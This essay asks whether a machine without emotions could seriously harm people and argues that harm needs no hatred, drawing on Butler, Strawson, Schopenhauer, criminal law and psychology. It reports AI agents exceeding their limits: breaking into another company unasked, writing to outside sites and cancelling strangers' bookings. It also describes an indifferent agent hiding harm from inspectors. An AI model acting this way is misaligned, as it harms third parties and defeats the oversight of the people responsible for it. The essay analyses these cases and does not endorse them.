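# Can a machine without emotions cause serious harm, and does harm require hatred?

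## What the question asks: harm, emotion and machines

A widely discussed argument about artificial intelligence (AI) holds that a machine could do people serious harm without hating them or feeling anything. The danger would come from the outcome it works towards and its ability to bring that outcome about. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, recalls spending time just over a decade ago among people who took their lead from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom feared that a very capable system might cause a catastrophe simply because nobody had built human welfare into its aims. The idea reached the headlines in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned in protest at how the company was building its systems and put the chance of AI killing everyone at about 10 per cent.

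Much of the public reply concerned motive. Ellis Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, observes that people picture machines rising against humanity because they attribute human emotions and drives to them, though machines have neither. He draws on Darwin to explain why an unfeeling machine might still destroy people. A living thing can survive without any conscious desire to survive, and a hypothetical AI system that rewrote its own code while competing for resources could likewise develop a tendency to protect itself without feeling anything.

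The columnist Fareed Zakaria starts from events instead in *AI nemusí být zlá. Co když bude nelidská?*, a Czech translation whose title means "AI need not be evil. What if it is inhuman?" He writes that a machine needs neither consciousness nor wishes of its own to be deadly. His example is from the summer of 2026, when programs belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. They had a hard cybersecurity problem to solve, and OpenAI had trained them to be persistent, cooperative and inventive. The danger Zakaria describes requires only training and a task, which already exist, while Cashmore's requires self-modifying systems in competition, which Cashmore treats as hypothetical. Zakaria's last step is weaker. He says it is easy to imagine such single-minded systems causing a catastrophe for humanity, but that doesn't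 show they are likely to cause one.

A columnist for the Cyprus Mail (2026) asked ChatGPT about the question. It replied that the scenario "doesn't require the AI to hate humans" and that it would be enough for the system's objective to represent human interests inadequately. The reply states the argument fairly but is poor evidence for it, because chatbots learn from human writing, where the argument has appeared for years.

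Sceptics have long thought the whole subject is misconceived. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, in Scientific American, attributes takeover stories to a misunderstanding of AI. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, the AI expert and entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan told Mounk that extinction by AI is "a made-up risk" that gets its prominence mainly from films and science fiction. Some of this criticism applies only to the film version, in which a computer becomes conscious and turns on its makers, and not to a machine that causes harm without hatred. Kaplan's doubt is broader, and he compares the danger to an alien landing, which he cannot rule out but does not worry about. An unfeeling machine might be just as unlikely to destroy humanity as an angry one.

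Other people find the lack of motive reassuring because they think computers have no free will and so can't have evil intentions. In *No ghost in the machine*, a reader's letter to an Arizona newspaper, Robert Gavlak calls this a misdirection, because a process with no motives can still have outcomes that nobody predicted.

These exchanges run three questions together:

- Can harm occur where there is no emotion?
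- Does harm by an agent, meaning something that chooses what to do, require hostility towards the person harmed?
- Is an agent without emotions safer than an agent that has them?

An avalanche can cause harm without emotion, but it makes no choices, so it cannot show what agents are like. An agent without malice (the desire to harm others as an end in itself) may still be indifferent and give other people's welfare no weight. People who agree that an unfeeling agent could kill may still disagree about whether it would be safer than a feeling one, because it would never act in rage, or more dangerous, because it would feel no reluctance to do harm.

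### Harm, wrong and blame

Philosophers most often define harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) gives the exact form: an event *e* is harmful overall for a person *S* if, and only if, *S* is better off in the closest possible world where *e* does not occur than *S* is as a result of *e*. A possible world is a complete way things could have gone, and the closest one differs as little as possible from what happened, apart from the absence of *e*. For example, a burst pipe harmed the family it flooded if they are worse off than they would have been in the same week with a sound pipe.

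This compares how a person is with how they would otherwise have been, which can give a different result from comparing them with how they were before. A drug that slows a wasting disease may leave a patient weaker than she was last month, but it helps her because she would be even weaker without it. A thief who intercepts a cheque harms his victim, even though the victim is no poorer than yesterday, because the victim would otherwise have received the money.

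The definition has problems. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) discusses a new paper by Adam Wingårdh, who criticises accounts of this kind but describes them as dominant. The best-known problem is pre-emption. Suppose a gunman kills a man one second before a second gunman's bullet would have. The victim is hardly worse off than he would otherwise have been, yet the first gunman surely harmed him. According to Immerman's *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, this has led some philosophers to suggest abandoning the definition, or even the notion of harm, though Immerman thinks a modified version of the definition survives. Omissions are also a problem. A man who does not give his neighbour a bicycle leaves her worse off than she would have been with it, but hardly anyone would say that he harmed her.

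In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh (2022) defends the view that harm is being worse off than before, which most philosophers reject because of cases like the stolen cheque, and considers another view, that harm is being badly off. The choice between these rival definitions matters little to the question about emotion, because they all describe the condition of the person harmed and leave out the state of mind of whoever caused the harm. This omission follows ordinary speech and is not an arbitrary way to settle the question, since people say that smallpox harmed its victims even though a virus feels no hostility.

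Smallpox killed or scarred vast numbers of people before vaccination ended it. The virus had no brain and no attitude to anyone, but it harmed its victims because it left them much worse off than they would have been without it. It did not wrong them, because wronging someone means failing to give them what one owes them, such as honesty or reasonable care, and a virus has no obligations.

A tree that falls on a passer-by is like the virus in this respect. But if a surveyor had warned the tree's owner that the trunk was rotten and she did nothing, she is to blame. To blame someone is to hold them answerable for what they did or failed to do, which makes sense only if they could have known better and acted otherwise. We can find fault with the owner without finding a motive in the tree, and the same is true of a machine and the company that built it.

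A driver who looks down at his phone and hits a cyclist has harmed and wronged her, and he is to blame, even though he had nothing against her and may not even have seen her. If the road had been empty, he would have been just as careless but harmed nobody. A careful driver whose newly serviced brakes fail may injure the cyclist just as badly and deserve no blame. The careless driver shows that an agent can do serious harm without hostility, but he does it through inattention. It takes more argument to establish whether an agent could do such harm deliberately and over a long period, in pursuit of something else.

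Dolan (2026), in *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm*, reports experiments with more than 6,000 participants, who gave up their own money to punish an algorithm that had treated them unfairly. They retaliated against unfair machines just as often as against unfair humans, although the algorithm could not feel the loss. If people react this way to a program that splits money unfairly, then an investigator cannot infer from public anger at an AI system whether the system bore anyone ill will.

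### Three things called emotion

"Machines have no emotions" can mean that machines lack any of three things. The first is felt experience, such as what it is like to be afraid. The second is an internal state that shapes behaviour, as when fear makes an animal freeze or run, narrows its attention and makes it avoid the place where it was frightened. The third is outward expression, such as a scream, a frown or a line of text with an exclamation mark.

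In people, the feeling of an emotion, the state that shapes behaviour and the outward expression usually occur together, so we use one word for all three. But they can occur separately. A card player delighted with her hand can keep the feeling off her face. A man who snaps at his colleagues all afternoon may sincerely deny being angry and realise only at supper that he was, after the anger had shaped his behaviour for hours. He may have felt it without noticing, but his behaviour would have been the same either way. A smiling face on a birthday card expresses happiness, though the card has neither the feeling nor the state.

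It is harder to tell whether a chatbot has emotions than whether a birthday card does. Clark, in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, describes teasing ChatGPT for ending an answer on a cliffhanger. It replied that the cliffhanger was intentional and added a grinning emoji. When he asked why it wanted to talk about such things, it called "want" a "figure of speech", but added that there was "optimization pressure" behind its conversational tactics. The emoji expresses emotion and the "figure of speech" remark denies desire, but both are text that training has made likely, so neither is much evidence about what is going on inside ChatGPT.

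To test whether a machine has a functional emotion, meaning an internal state that shapes behaviour as an emotion would, researchers have to look at its internals and change them. The term doesn't imply that the machine feels anything. The critic George Scialabba writes that researchers have made such a system sycophantic or truculent at will by adjusting individual neurons, its small units of calculation. This is a layman's summary, and a surly tone falls short of anger, but the result indicates how such a test could work.

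The denial that machines have emotions therefore needs to be split into three claims. The claim that they don't express emotion is plainly false, since chatbots routinely write emotional sentences. Whether they have internal states that work like emotions can be tested by experiment. They may have no felt experience, but there is no agreed test for it. Felt experience matters a great deal to how people ought to treat a machine. It seems less important for predicting what the machine will do, since it might be enough to watch for states that drive behaviour the way fear or anger would. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* disagrees, arguing that predictions do depend on whether a machine is conscious and whether it wants anything.

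### How a machine comes to have an objective

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns text into a guess about what comes next. On another occasion, a guest of Mounk's compared the numbers to trillions of knobs that a training program tunes trillions of times, until the machine can hold a conversation. People understand the tuning but do not fully understand why the finished settings work, so when a model does something odd, its makers often cannot say exactly why.

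Predicting text does not by itself make a useful assistant, so developers then train the model by reward. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and a person or an automatic checker scores the attempt. Over many rounds, the training program adjusts the numbers inside the model to make what the model did in high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is called a "reward", but nothing in the procedure requires the model to enjoy it.

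An objective here means the outcome or score that a system's choices tend to bring about, whether or not the system feels anything about it. It may differ from the one its makers intended. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes two agents that pursued unintended objectives without any hostility. Researchers trained one to open chests with keys, but it also picked up the goal of collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful it gathered them and ignored the chests. The other, trained where trees were abundant, learned to harvest them as fast as possible, and in new surroundings it stripped the forest.

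Something similar may happen with far more capable systems. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a commentator's post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that repeatedly rewarding success gives a system a general tendency to pursue it. The system tends to finish its current task, repeat the kinds of action that succeeded before, and gain abilities that make it more successful. This is an outsider's inference from behaviour. It fits the key-collecting case reasonably well, but nobody has identified the goal by examining the numbers that make up the system.

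A machine agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards an objective. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier text-generating AI by their ability to act, with direct effects on their surroundings and on the systems they connect to. A chatbot can tell someone that a gym class is full, whereas *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) mentions an agent that got its user into a full class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. Those people lost places they would otherwise have had, which is a small harm on the comparative definition.

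The gym booking is also a simple case of misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. This differs from misuse, such as criminals getting an obedient system to write fraudulent emails, because the fault lies in what the system itself pursues. Companies now apply the term misalignment to their own products. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI promised in September to publish a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, after keeping quiet about an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites.

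The word "misalignment" covers a very wide range. For Clark, a chatbot that keeps someone talking slightly longer than necessary is a trivial case. He takes misalignment seriously once a system can access bank accounts, computer networks or weapons and acts too quickly for human supervisors to keep up. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* objects to predictions of catastrophe on the grounds that definitions of misalignment share only the idea that the goals or behaviour are unintended or undesirable from a human point of view. It is fairly easy to show that a system is misaligned in that weak sense, but an argument that it would take power away from humanity needs a much stronger sense of misalignment, which has to be established separately.

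## Hatred, resentment, malice and indifference told apart

A misaligned system may have no attitude toward the people it harms. The agent that cancelled strangers' gym reservations presumably had nothing against them. But in everyday English "hatred" covers nearly every way of being against someone, and a system might lack one hostile attitude while having something close to another. We can distinguish these attitudes fairly well by what provokes them and what would satisfy them.

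### Resentment as an answer to a wrong

In *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, the eighteenth-century English clergyman Joseph Butler set out to explain why a benevolent God had given people a passion that seems opposed to benevolence. He first distinguished two kinds of anger. One of them, sudden anger, is an instinct, as automatic as shutting one's eyes when something flies at them. Infants and animals have it, and a blow or an obstacle triggers it without any thought of who is at fault. Its purpose is to help people resist force when there is no time to think.

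Settled resentment, by contrast, depends on the thought that somebody has done wrong. Butler calls a wrong an "injury" and distinguishes it from mere harm, much as we distinguished the negligent owner of a rotten tree from the smallpox virus. He thinks we would call a man mad if he coolly resented a harm that he did not see as an injury. As evidence, he points out that we resent an act more when it comes from a friend or someone we have helped, and less when it comes from a mistake or a strong temptation. People who hear of a failed plot are indignant even though it left nobody worse off.

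Butler argues that carelessness is itself a fault, because people expect a certain attention from one another as their due. The cyclist can therefore resent the driver who was looking at his phone, even though he meant her no harm.

More than two centuries later, the British philosopher Strawson (1962) made this expectation central to his account in *Freedom and Resentment*. Suppose someone treads on my hand. The pain may be the same whether he did it by accident while trying to help me, in contemptuous disregard of my existence, or out of a wish to hurt me. But I will resent the contempt and the malevolence in a way that I won't resent the accident. Strawson's explanation is that people demand some degree of goodwill or regard from each other, and we feel resentment when someone's conduct shows that he has not met this demand. Mason (2013), in *Attitudes, Reactive*, places resentment in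 a larger class of attitudes that respond to the good, ill or indifferent will people show each other. Gratitude also belongs to this class, as does remorse, in which people hold themselves to the demand.

To resent someone, an agent must at least treat some regard as owed to it and interpret that person's conduct as a refusal of that regard. Being thwarted is not enough. A chess program that loses its queen has suffered a setback, but it simply looks for the best remaining move. To resent its opponent, it would need some notion that the opponent owed it better treatment. A program can lack that notion and still be very good at removing obstacles.

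Strawson also sorts excuses by how they end resentment. "He didn't know" and "he was pushed" show that the person's goodwill was intact, so we stop resenting what he did but still treat him as someone who can be blamed. "He's only a child" makes us doubt that he can be blamed at all. We then tend to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, in which we see a person as something to manage, treat, train or avoid. This attitude can include fear, repulsion, pity and some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. We can fight or negotiate with someone we see this way, but we can't quarrel or reason with him.

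Most people who think clearly about a faulty machine take the objective attitude to it. Butler would have approved, because he considers it as absurd to resent someone who did no wrong as to hold settled anger at an inanimate thing. Participants in Dolan's experiments showed something rather like that anger when they paid to punish an algorithm. A machine may also take the objective attitude to people. An agent with a goal and no demand for regard would treat people as things to be predicted, used or avoided, since it would have no other way to treat them. That need not be cruel, because the attitude leaves open how much weight a person's welfare gets. A doctor may take it to a delirious patient and act entirely for his good.

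### Hatred and malice

Hatred is harder to define than resentment. According to *Hatred as an Attitude* (2010), David Hume thought hatred could not be defined, and Aristotle called it both an emotion and painless, which has puzzled his interpreters. Immanuel Kant compared anger to water bursting through a dam and hatred to a river that cuts its bed ever deeper. In his view, an angry person shows their anger, while a person who hates may hide their hatred for years.

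In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle distinguishes hatred from anger. Anger is always directed at particular people, whereas one can hate a whole class, such as thieves. An angry man wants the other person to suffer in return and to know why, while a man who hates would rather the other did not exist and does not much care whether he feels anything. Aristotle also thought that time could cure anger but not hatred.

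From a distance, then, extermination out of hatred could look much like removal by someone with no feelings about the victims, because in both cases people disappear and nobody takes much interest in their suffering. The difference would show if the victims moved away, since a settler who hates them may follow, while one who wants only the land loses interest in them.

Malice, the wish to harm for harm's sake, can exist without long-standing hatred, as when a bored teenager torments a stranger's cat. Butler traces malice and revenge to the abuse of resentment, which happens when people imagine a wrong, exaggerate a real one, or inflict pain simply because it gratifies them. He says indignation at cruelty is not malice, even when it comes with a wish to see the cruelty punished.

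In 1840, the German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer traced all human conduct to three motives: egoism, which seeks one's own good; malice, which seeks another's suffering; and compassion, which seeks another's good. He says egoism can lead to every kind of crime, but the egoist causes pain only as a means or a side effect, while the malicious person causes it for its own sake. His motto for extreme egoism is to help nobody, and to injure anybody if it brings some advantage, while his motto for malice is to injure everybody as much as possible, whether or not there is anything to gain.

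To convey the strength of egoism with the most extreme image he could find, Schopenhauer wrote that many a man would be capable of killing another just to grease his boots with the victim's fat. He added that he was not sure this was an exaggeration. The killer in this image bears his victim no grudge and takes no pleasure in the death; he only wants the grease. The image is horrible because the gain is so small, and so small a gain is enough for him only because he gives the victim's life no weight.

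This man may not represent cold indifference in general, because Schopenhauer also says that whatever opposes a person's egoism provokes his dislike, anger and hate. If the victim had struggled, the man with the boots might have come to hate him within a minute. In people, indifference to others tends to turn into hostility toward anyone who gets in the way. This is a fact about human temperament and doesn't follow from the definitions.

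### A dam builder's choice

A little arithmetic makes the difference between caring, indifferent and malicious agents exact. Suppose a builder must choose one of three sites for a dam. The upper site yields 100 units of power and harms nobody. The middle site yields 101 units but harms 1,000 people, whose farms it floods. The lower site yields only 60 units and harms 5,000. The builder picks the site with the highest value, where

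value = output + *c* × others' welfare

and others' welfare falls by 1 for each person harmed. The number *c* is the weight the builder gives to other people. It is positive for someone who cares about them, zero for someone who is indifferent and negative for someone malicious. It can also be read as a price: at *c* = 0.002 the builder would give up two units of power, but no more, to spare a thousand people.

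| Site | Output | People harmed | Value at *c* = 0.002 | Value at *c* = 0 | Value at *c* = −0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 100 | 0 | **100** | 100 | 100 |
| Middle | 101 | 1,000 | 99 | **101** | 121 |
| Lower | 60 | 5,000 | 50 | 60 | **160** |

The indifferent builder floods 1,000 people for one extra unit of power. He has nothing against them, and would have left them alone if the middle site had yielded 99 units. Very little concern would have saved them. If he counted each person flooded as a loss of *c* units, the middle site would be worth 101 − 1,000*c*, which is less than the 100 units he could get elsewhere whenever *c* is above 0.001.

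The malicious builder chooses the lower site, although it gives him 41 units less than he could have had. This is spite, harming others at a loss to oneself, and an indifferent agent never shows it. To tell whether a builder is malicious, an observer should therefore look for cases where the harm left the builder worse off, since harm that also benefited him is poor evidence either way.

The lower site ranks above the middle one only when *c* is below −0.01025, so every builder with a *c* between −0.01025 and 0.001 floods the middle valley. That range includes a man who mildly dislikes the villagers, one who has never thought about them, and one who is a little sorry for them but not enough to choose another site. The flooded families can't tell from the flood which attitude the builder had.

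Now suppose the government fines the builder 2 units for using either harmful site. The indifferent builder's middle site falls to 99, so he moves to the upper one, though he is no kinder than before. The malicious builder's lower site falls from 160 to 158, and he stays there. Moving him would take a fine of more than 60 units, while any fine above 1 unit moves the indifferent builder. People can bargain with an indifferent man because he gains nothing from their suffering itself, so a small change in prices is enough to change his choice.

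Indifference would be almost benign if fines always worked, but a fine works only as well as the inspection that enforces it. The builder who gives no weight to the villagers has no particular respect for the fine either. If he can hide the flooding from the inspectors for less than one unit of power, the middle site is again his best choice.

The formula is a simplification. Nobody gives all other people the same weight, and a man may be devoted to his own village and malicious towards the next. If the builder is resentful, *c* falls for people who seem to have wronged him and recovers if they apologise. A small positive weight may not prevent serious harm. At *c* = 0.002, the builder would still flood a thousand people for three extra units. No ordinary value of *c* describes a person who refuses to flood anyone's home however much he would gain, because he is following a rule.

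The formula describes choices and has no term for feelings. A program could have a negative *c* built into its objective and would then seek out harm, even at a loss to itself, without feeling anything. Its effects would be those of malice, though in people malice usually comes with emotion. So the lack of felt hatred does not guarantee a *c* of zero or more, and only experiments can show whether training ever gives a language model a negative *c*.

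### How the law grades fault

Criminal lawyers have long dealt with killers who did not hate their victims. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for state legislatures, has four main grades of fault. A person acts purposely if he aims at the result, and knowingly if he is practically certain that it will follow. He acts recklessly if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it. He is negligent if he should have noticed such a risk but did not.

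The dam builders fit these grades. The malicious one harms people purposely. The indifferent one harms them knowingly, because he has seen the map and knows the valley will flood, though harm isn't his aim. If he thought there was a one in five chance of a flood and went ahead for one unit of power, he would be reckless. If he had never bothered to look at the map, he would be negligent.

Under the Model Penal Code, a builder who intends to kill people and one who knows his work will kill them have both committed murder if people die. The second builder's indifference does not lessen the crime. A reckless killing is normally the lesser crime of manslaughter, but it counts as murder when the circumstances show "extreme indifference to the value of human life". The usual example is someone who fires a gun into an occupied house without caring whether he hits anybody, and who may not know who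 lives there.

Under the Code, an extreme emotional disturbance with a reasonable explanation reduces an intentional killing from murder to manslaughter. The older legal phrase for the mental state in murder, "malice aforethought", is misleading because judges extended it centuries ago to cover killers who had no malice in the ordinary sense.

Civil law also separates ill will from intention. Open Casebook's *Intentional Torts* includes the case of Brian Dailey, a small boy who moved a lawn chair just as Ruth Garratt was about to sit on it. She fell and broke her hip. The trial judge found that the boy had no wish to injure her and had tried to get the chair back under her in time. The Supreme Court of Washington still sent the case back for a finding on whether he had known, with substantial certainty, that she would try to sit where the chair had been. That knowledge would be enough to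 make him liable, even if he had no wish to injure her.

These rules were made for people who can understand and obey them, so they don't show that a machine could be guilty. They grade blame and don't measure how often each kind of harm happens. Still, legislators probably wrote a rule about extreme indifference because some people kill without hating anyone.

### Violence for gain

Psychologists have traditionally divided aggression into two kinds. Hostile aggression is impulsive and angry, and aims to hurt. Instrumental aggression is planned and fairly calm, and the injury is a means to something else, such as money. The standard examples are a man hitting another in a bar quarrel for the first kind and a mugging for the second.

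In 2001 the psychologists Brad Bushman and Craig Anderson proposed abandoning the division between hostile and instrumental aggression. They argued that it combines things that can vary independently: whether an act is planned, whether the person is angry, and what he ultimately wants. A woman who has hated her brother-in-law for ten years may plan his poisoning carefully, and her aim is still to hurt him. A frightened burglar may hit a householder on impulse, wanting only to get away. Many acts also have several motives. Bushman and Anderson suggested distinguishing an act's immediate goal from its ultimate goal.

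They are right that calm planning is a bad test of indifference, but their criticism does not affect the sign of *c*. We can still ask whether the poisoner, the burglar or the mugger wants the victim's harm for itself or would drop it if the same gain were available elsewhere, though this is harder to answer than the old labels suggest.

Michael Woodworth and Stephen Porter used prison files to examine the homicides of 125 offenders imprisoned in Canada. They compared offenders who scored high on a standard checklist for psychopathy with those who did not. Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include shallow emotion, callousness and a lack of remorse. Among the psychopathic offenders, 93.3 per cent had committed an instrumental homicide, meaning one that was planned and directed at a goal, compared with 48.4 per cent of the others.

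The second number matters as much as the first, which people usually quote as evidence that those who feel little for others kill in cold blood. Nearly half of the killers without the disorder had also killed in pursuit of a goal, so a person need not be emotionally abnormal to do so. But "instrumental" here means planned and done for a purpose, and by Bushman and Anderson's argument some of these killers may well have hated their victims too. Prison files also cover only people who were caught, and investigators reconstructed the motives afterwards.

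For violence short of killing, the pattern is less clear. Psychopathic offenders commit angry assaults as well as calculated ones, and in an earlier sample most of their violent acts had no outside goal. In the files of 65 Canadian federal offenders, reactive offences (responses to provocation) were more severe than calculated ones. Psychopathic offenders do have emotions. They get angry, want things and enjoy getting them, but they mostly lack the concern, fear and remorse that might hold somebody else back.

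### Seeing the victim as less than human

Experiments, unlike prison files, can vary people's motives. *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (Rai, Valdesolo and Graham, 2017) reports five studies testing whether people accept harm to others more easily when they see the victims as having less of a mind. It defines dehumanisation as seeing less capacity in someone to plan, to suffer, or to feel love and anger. Calling a person vermin did not count by itself, because someone who uses the insult may still know that the target is human.

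The main distinction was between harm for gain and harm that people think the victim deserves. In the first study, 187 Americans gave their views either on sweatshop goods and animal experiments or on executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers. The less mind people saw in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals, the more they approved of using them (a correlation of −0.39). There was almost no correlation for murderers and enemy soldiers (−0.01).

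That comparison mixed very different practices, so the second study used only drone strikes. The researchers asked some of the 101 participants about strikes that killed terrorists and others about strikes that also killed Iraqi civilians. Participants who saw less mind in the civilians tended to approve of the strikes more (−0.34), but there was no clear link between approval and how much mind they saw in the terrorists (0.11, too weak to distinguish from chance).

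The third study was designed to establish cause. In it, 363 people imagined that they could break a stranger's thumb without anybody finding out. Some would receive $2 million for doing so, while others learned that the stranger recruited poor young women into prostitution. In both groups, the stranger was either just "a man" or John, aged 29, ambitious and imaginative but also insecure. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to break his thumb for the money averaged 4.64 when he was just a man and 3.90 when he was John. Willingness to break it as punishment hardly changed, at 4.04 and 4.13.

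This study bears most directly on whether dehumanising someone makes people readier to harm him for gain, but its evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect for money passed the usual statistical test, but the test of whether it was larger than the effect for punishment did not quite pass (*P* = 0.086, when the usual threshold is 0.05). Participants' willingness to harm the stranger at all seems more telling. Even when he had a name and worries of his own, and nobody had given them a reason to dislike him, their average answer for the money was close to the middle of the scale.

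The remaining studies reversed the order and tested whether imagining harm changes how people see the victim. In the fourth, 352 people read about an ordinary stranger or a cruel one. Those who imagined pricking the ordinary stranger's finger for $10 rated his mental capacities at 3.91 out of 5, compared with 4.46 among people who imagined no harm. When people imagined punishing the cruel stranger, their ratings of him rose slightly, if anything. In the fifth study, the stranger was asleep, which lowered everybody's ratings of him. Imagining the pinprick for money now made no difference, but imagining it as punishment raised the ratings from 2.98 to 3.60. Rai and colleagues think people who punish want a victim who can understand why he is suffering, as Aristotle's angry man does.

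All of this was hypothetical, and the participants were online volunteers who earned 25 cents each. Ticking a box about breaking someone's thumb is very different from breaking it. Critics led by Katrina Fincher also thought the definition of dehumanisation was too narrow. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham answer in *Reply to Fincher et al* (2018) that precision is a merit. They also note that the critics accept the finding that matters here, that people who see less mind in a victim become apathetic, and apathy makes it easier to harm him for gain.

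### How much violence is moral

Indifference may well explain only a small part of human violence. Transcend's *Beastly* describes *Virtuous Violence*, a book by the anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai, who is also the first author of the thumb study. Fiske and Rai argue that many violent people believe they are doing right, and that the usual explanations of violence, as a cold solution to a problem or a loss of self-control, are often wrong. Brothers kill a sister to restore the family's honour, gangs defend their territory, police beat a suspect they think deserves it, and a suicide bomber gives up his own life, which pure egoism would not easily explain.

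In such cases emotions cause much of the harm. The attacker blames his victim, and people can only blame someone who could have acted otherwise. Rai and colleagues mention Elliot Rodger, who carried out a mass shooting in California in 2014 and said he was punishing women for ignoring him. He recognized that women think, feel and choose, and was enraged because they had chosen other men. Strawson's account explains this better than any theory of indifference could, because Rodger believed that women owed him regard and resented them for withholding it.

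If Fiske and Rai are right, a good deal of human violence would not happen among agents incapable of resentment. Their argument concerns how common different motives are and doesn't show that harm requires resentment. Rai's own work describes harm without it. Behavioral Scientist's *Our Enemies Are Human. That’s Why We Want To Kill Them*, which explains the thumb study and its companion studies for general readers, gives the example of someone who shoots a person to steal his money. The original paper's larger examples are slavery and colonisation. The three psychologists also suggest that when the Nazis compared Jews to rats, the comparison may have mainly dulled the German public's sympathy, and done less to inflame the officials who did the killing. They offer no direct evidence for this, but it is a reminder that a few hostile people may depend on the indifference of many others, and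 that counting motives among killers alone would miss most of the people involved.

A robber who shoots a stranger for his wallet harms him seriously and deliberately without hostility towards him. One clear case like this is enough to show that an agent can do so, which means we don't need to know how much human violence comes from gain and how much from moral anger. Nobody has a reliable figure for that. People who say that a machine would have to hate us before it could set out to do something that kills us are setting a condition that we don't apply to ordinary criminals.

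We can learn only so much about indifference from human cases. Strawson thought that people can keep up the objective attitude only for a while, because we are too deeply involved with one another to treat everybody as something to be managed. Even the coldest contract killer may care about his mother. So history has no examples of an agent that is indifferent to everyone all the time, and we can't infer from human killers how such an agent would behave.

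The other reason is that the robber has feelings, even if he has none for his victim. He wants the money, looks forward to spending it and fears the police. Schopenhauer took it as an axiom that nothing moves the will except weal and woe, by which he meant roughly what satisfies it and what thwarts it. If satisfaction and frustration must be felt to move the will, then a being without feelings would have no motives and would harm nobody. No study of human beings can test that idea, because every human being who ever pursued a goal had feelings while doing so.

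## Pursuing a goal without feeling anything

The science writer Michael Chorost gives a modern version of Schopenhauer's axiom in Slate's *Let Artificial Intelligence Evolve* (2016). He argues that a machine without feelings cannot want anything, and so cannot set out to do anything, least of all against human resistance. He was answering Bostrom, who had imagined a machine covering the Earth with solar panels and nuclear reactors to realise its values. Chorost replies that a machine must feel something before it can value anything. His argument goes further than the common remark that machines lack a drive to dominate, because it would rule out aims of every kind.

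We can set out his argument in five steps:

1. To threaten humanity, a machine must act independently and find ways round people who resist it.
2. To act like that, it must want some outcomes and dislike others.
3. Only something that feels can want.
4. Today's computers feel nothing.
5. So today's computers cannot threaten humanity.

Chorost also argues that if machines ever come to feel, they will have to develop a moral sense to survive among humans who punish bad behaviour, long before they could think of tiling the planet. The SelfAwarePatterns blog post *Let artificial intelligence evolve?* accepts what he says about wanting but calls this part naive. Evolution in a harsh environment might produce something with the morals of a shark, which eats its siblings in the womb. Humans evolved among others who punished them, and some still shoot strangers for their wallets. So any reassurance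 in Chorost's argument has to come from the five steps.

Those steps lead to the conclusion only if "want" means the same thing in each. A machine plausibly needs wants to get past resistance if wanting is tending to bring about an outcome and trying other ways when blocked. But for it to be plausible that only feeling creatures want, wanting has to be something like longing. Chorost therefore needs a reason to think that nothing can pursue an outcome without longing for it.

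The closest he comes is to describe sensations as "a cognitive shortcut to knowing what is beneficial and what isn't". Eating feels good and hunger feels bad, so an animal needn't work out what its body requires. If feeling is a shortcut, there is presumably a way to get the same knowledge without it. For example, an engineer can build a robot that measures its own battery and drives to the charger when the level falls below 20 per cent.

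### Dennett's intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett developed a way of talking about wants that leaves open whether anyone feels them. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) considers how someone playing chess against a computer might predict its next move. The player could trace the electricity through its circuits, which Dennett calls the physical stance, but this would take far too long. The player could also take the design stance, which means following the program's instructions and assuming that the machine works properly, but even in 1971 the best chess programs were too complicated for their own designers to do this. The remaining option is the intentional stance, in which the player asks which move would be most rational, given the computer's goals and its information about the game.

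*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes how to predict what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent. We first work out what it ought to believe given its position and what it ought to want given its purpose. We then predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants in light of those beliefs. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we predict that it will go to the cheese.

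In the 1971 paper, Dennett says only that people can predict what the chess computer will do by treating it as if it had desires, whether or not it is conscious. He does not claim that it really has them. Ten years later he went further, claiming that anything whose behavior can be predicted this way, reliably and in detail, is a believer in the fullest sense. We can accept the first claim and reject the second. The first is enough here because people in danger from a machine mainly need to know what it will do.

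This method is too easy to apply. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths. If lightning can want things, we learn very little about a machine by calling it goal-directed. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests that such talk is worth having when it picks out a pattern we would otherwise miss. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. A physiological description would probably not reveal what those ways have in common, and we see it only when we say that the animal is after food.

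A thermostat doesn't pass this test. Its sensor and switch explain everything it does, so we don't need to say that it wants the room at 20 degrees. If someone jams the switch, the thermostat won't use another way to heat the room.

A bacterium such as *E. coli* does somewhat better. It swims in a fairly straight line, tumbles, and sets off again in a random direction. It tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising, so on the whole it drifts towards the food, and follows if the food moves. It has no nervous system, and hardly anyone believes it feels hungry. But it has only one method, and it cannot plan a detour that first takes it away from the food.

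A chess program can give something up now to gain more later. It may win one game by trading queens and another by pushing a pawn, and we would struggle to say what those moves have in common without mentioning winning. The program therefore meets Bennett's condition, and Dennett's method works well on it.

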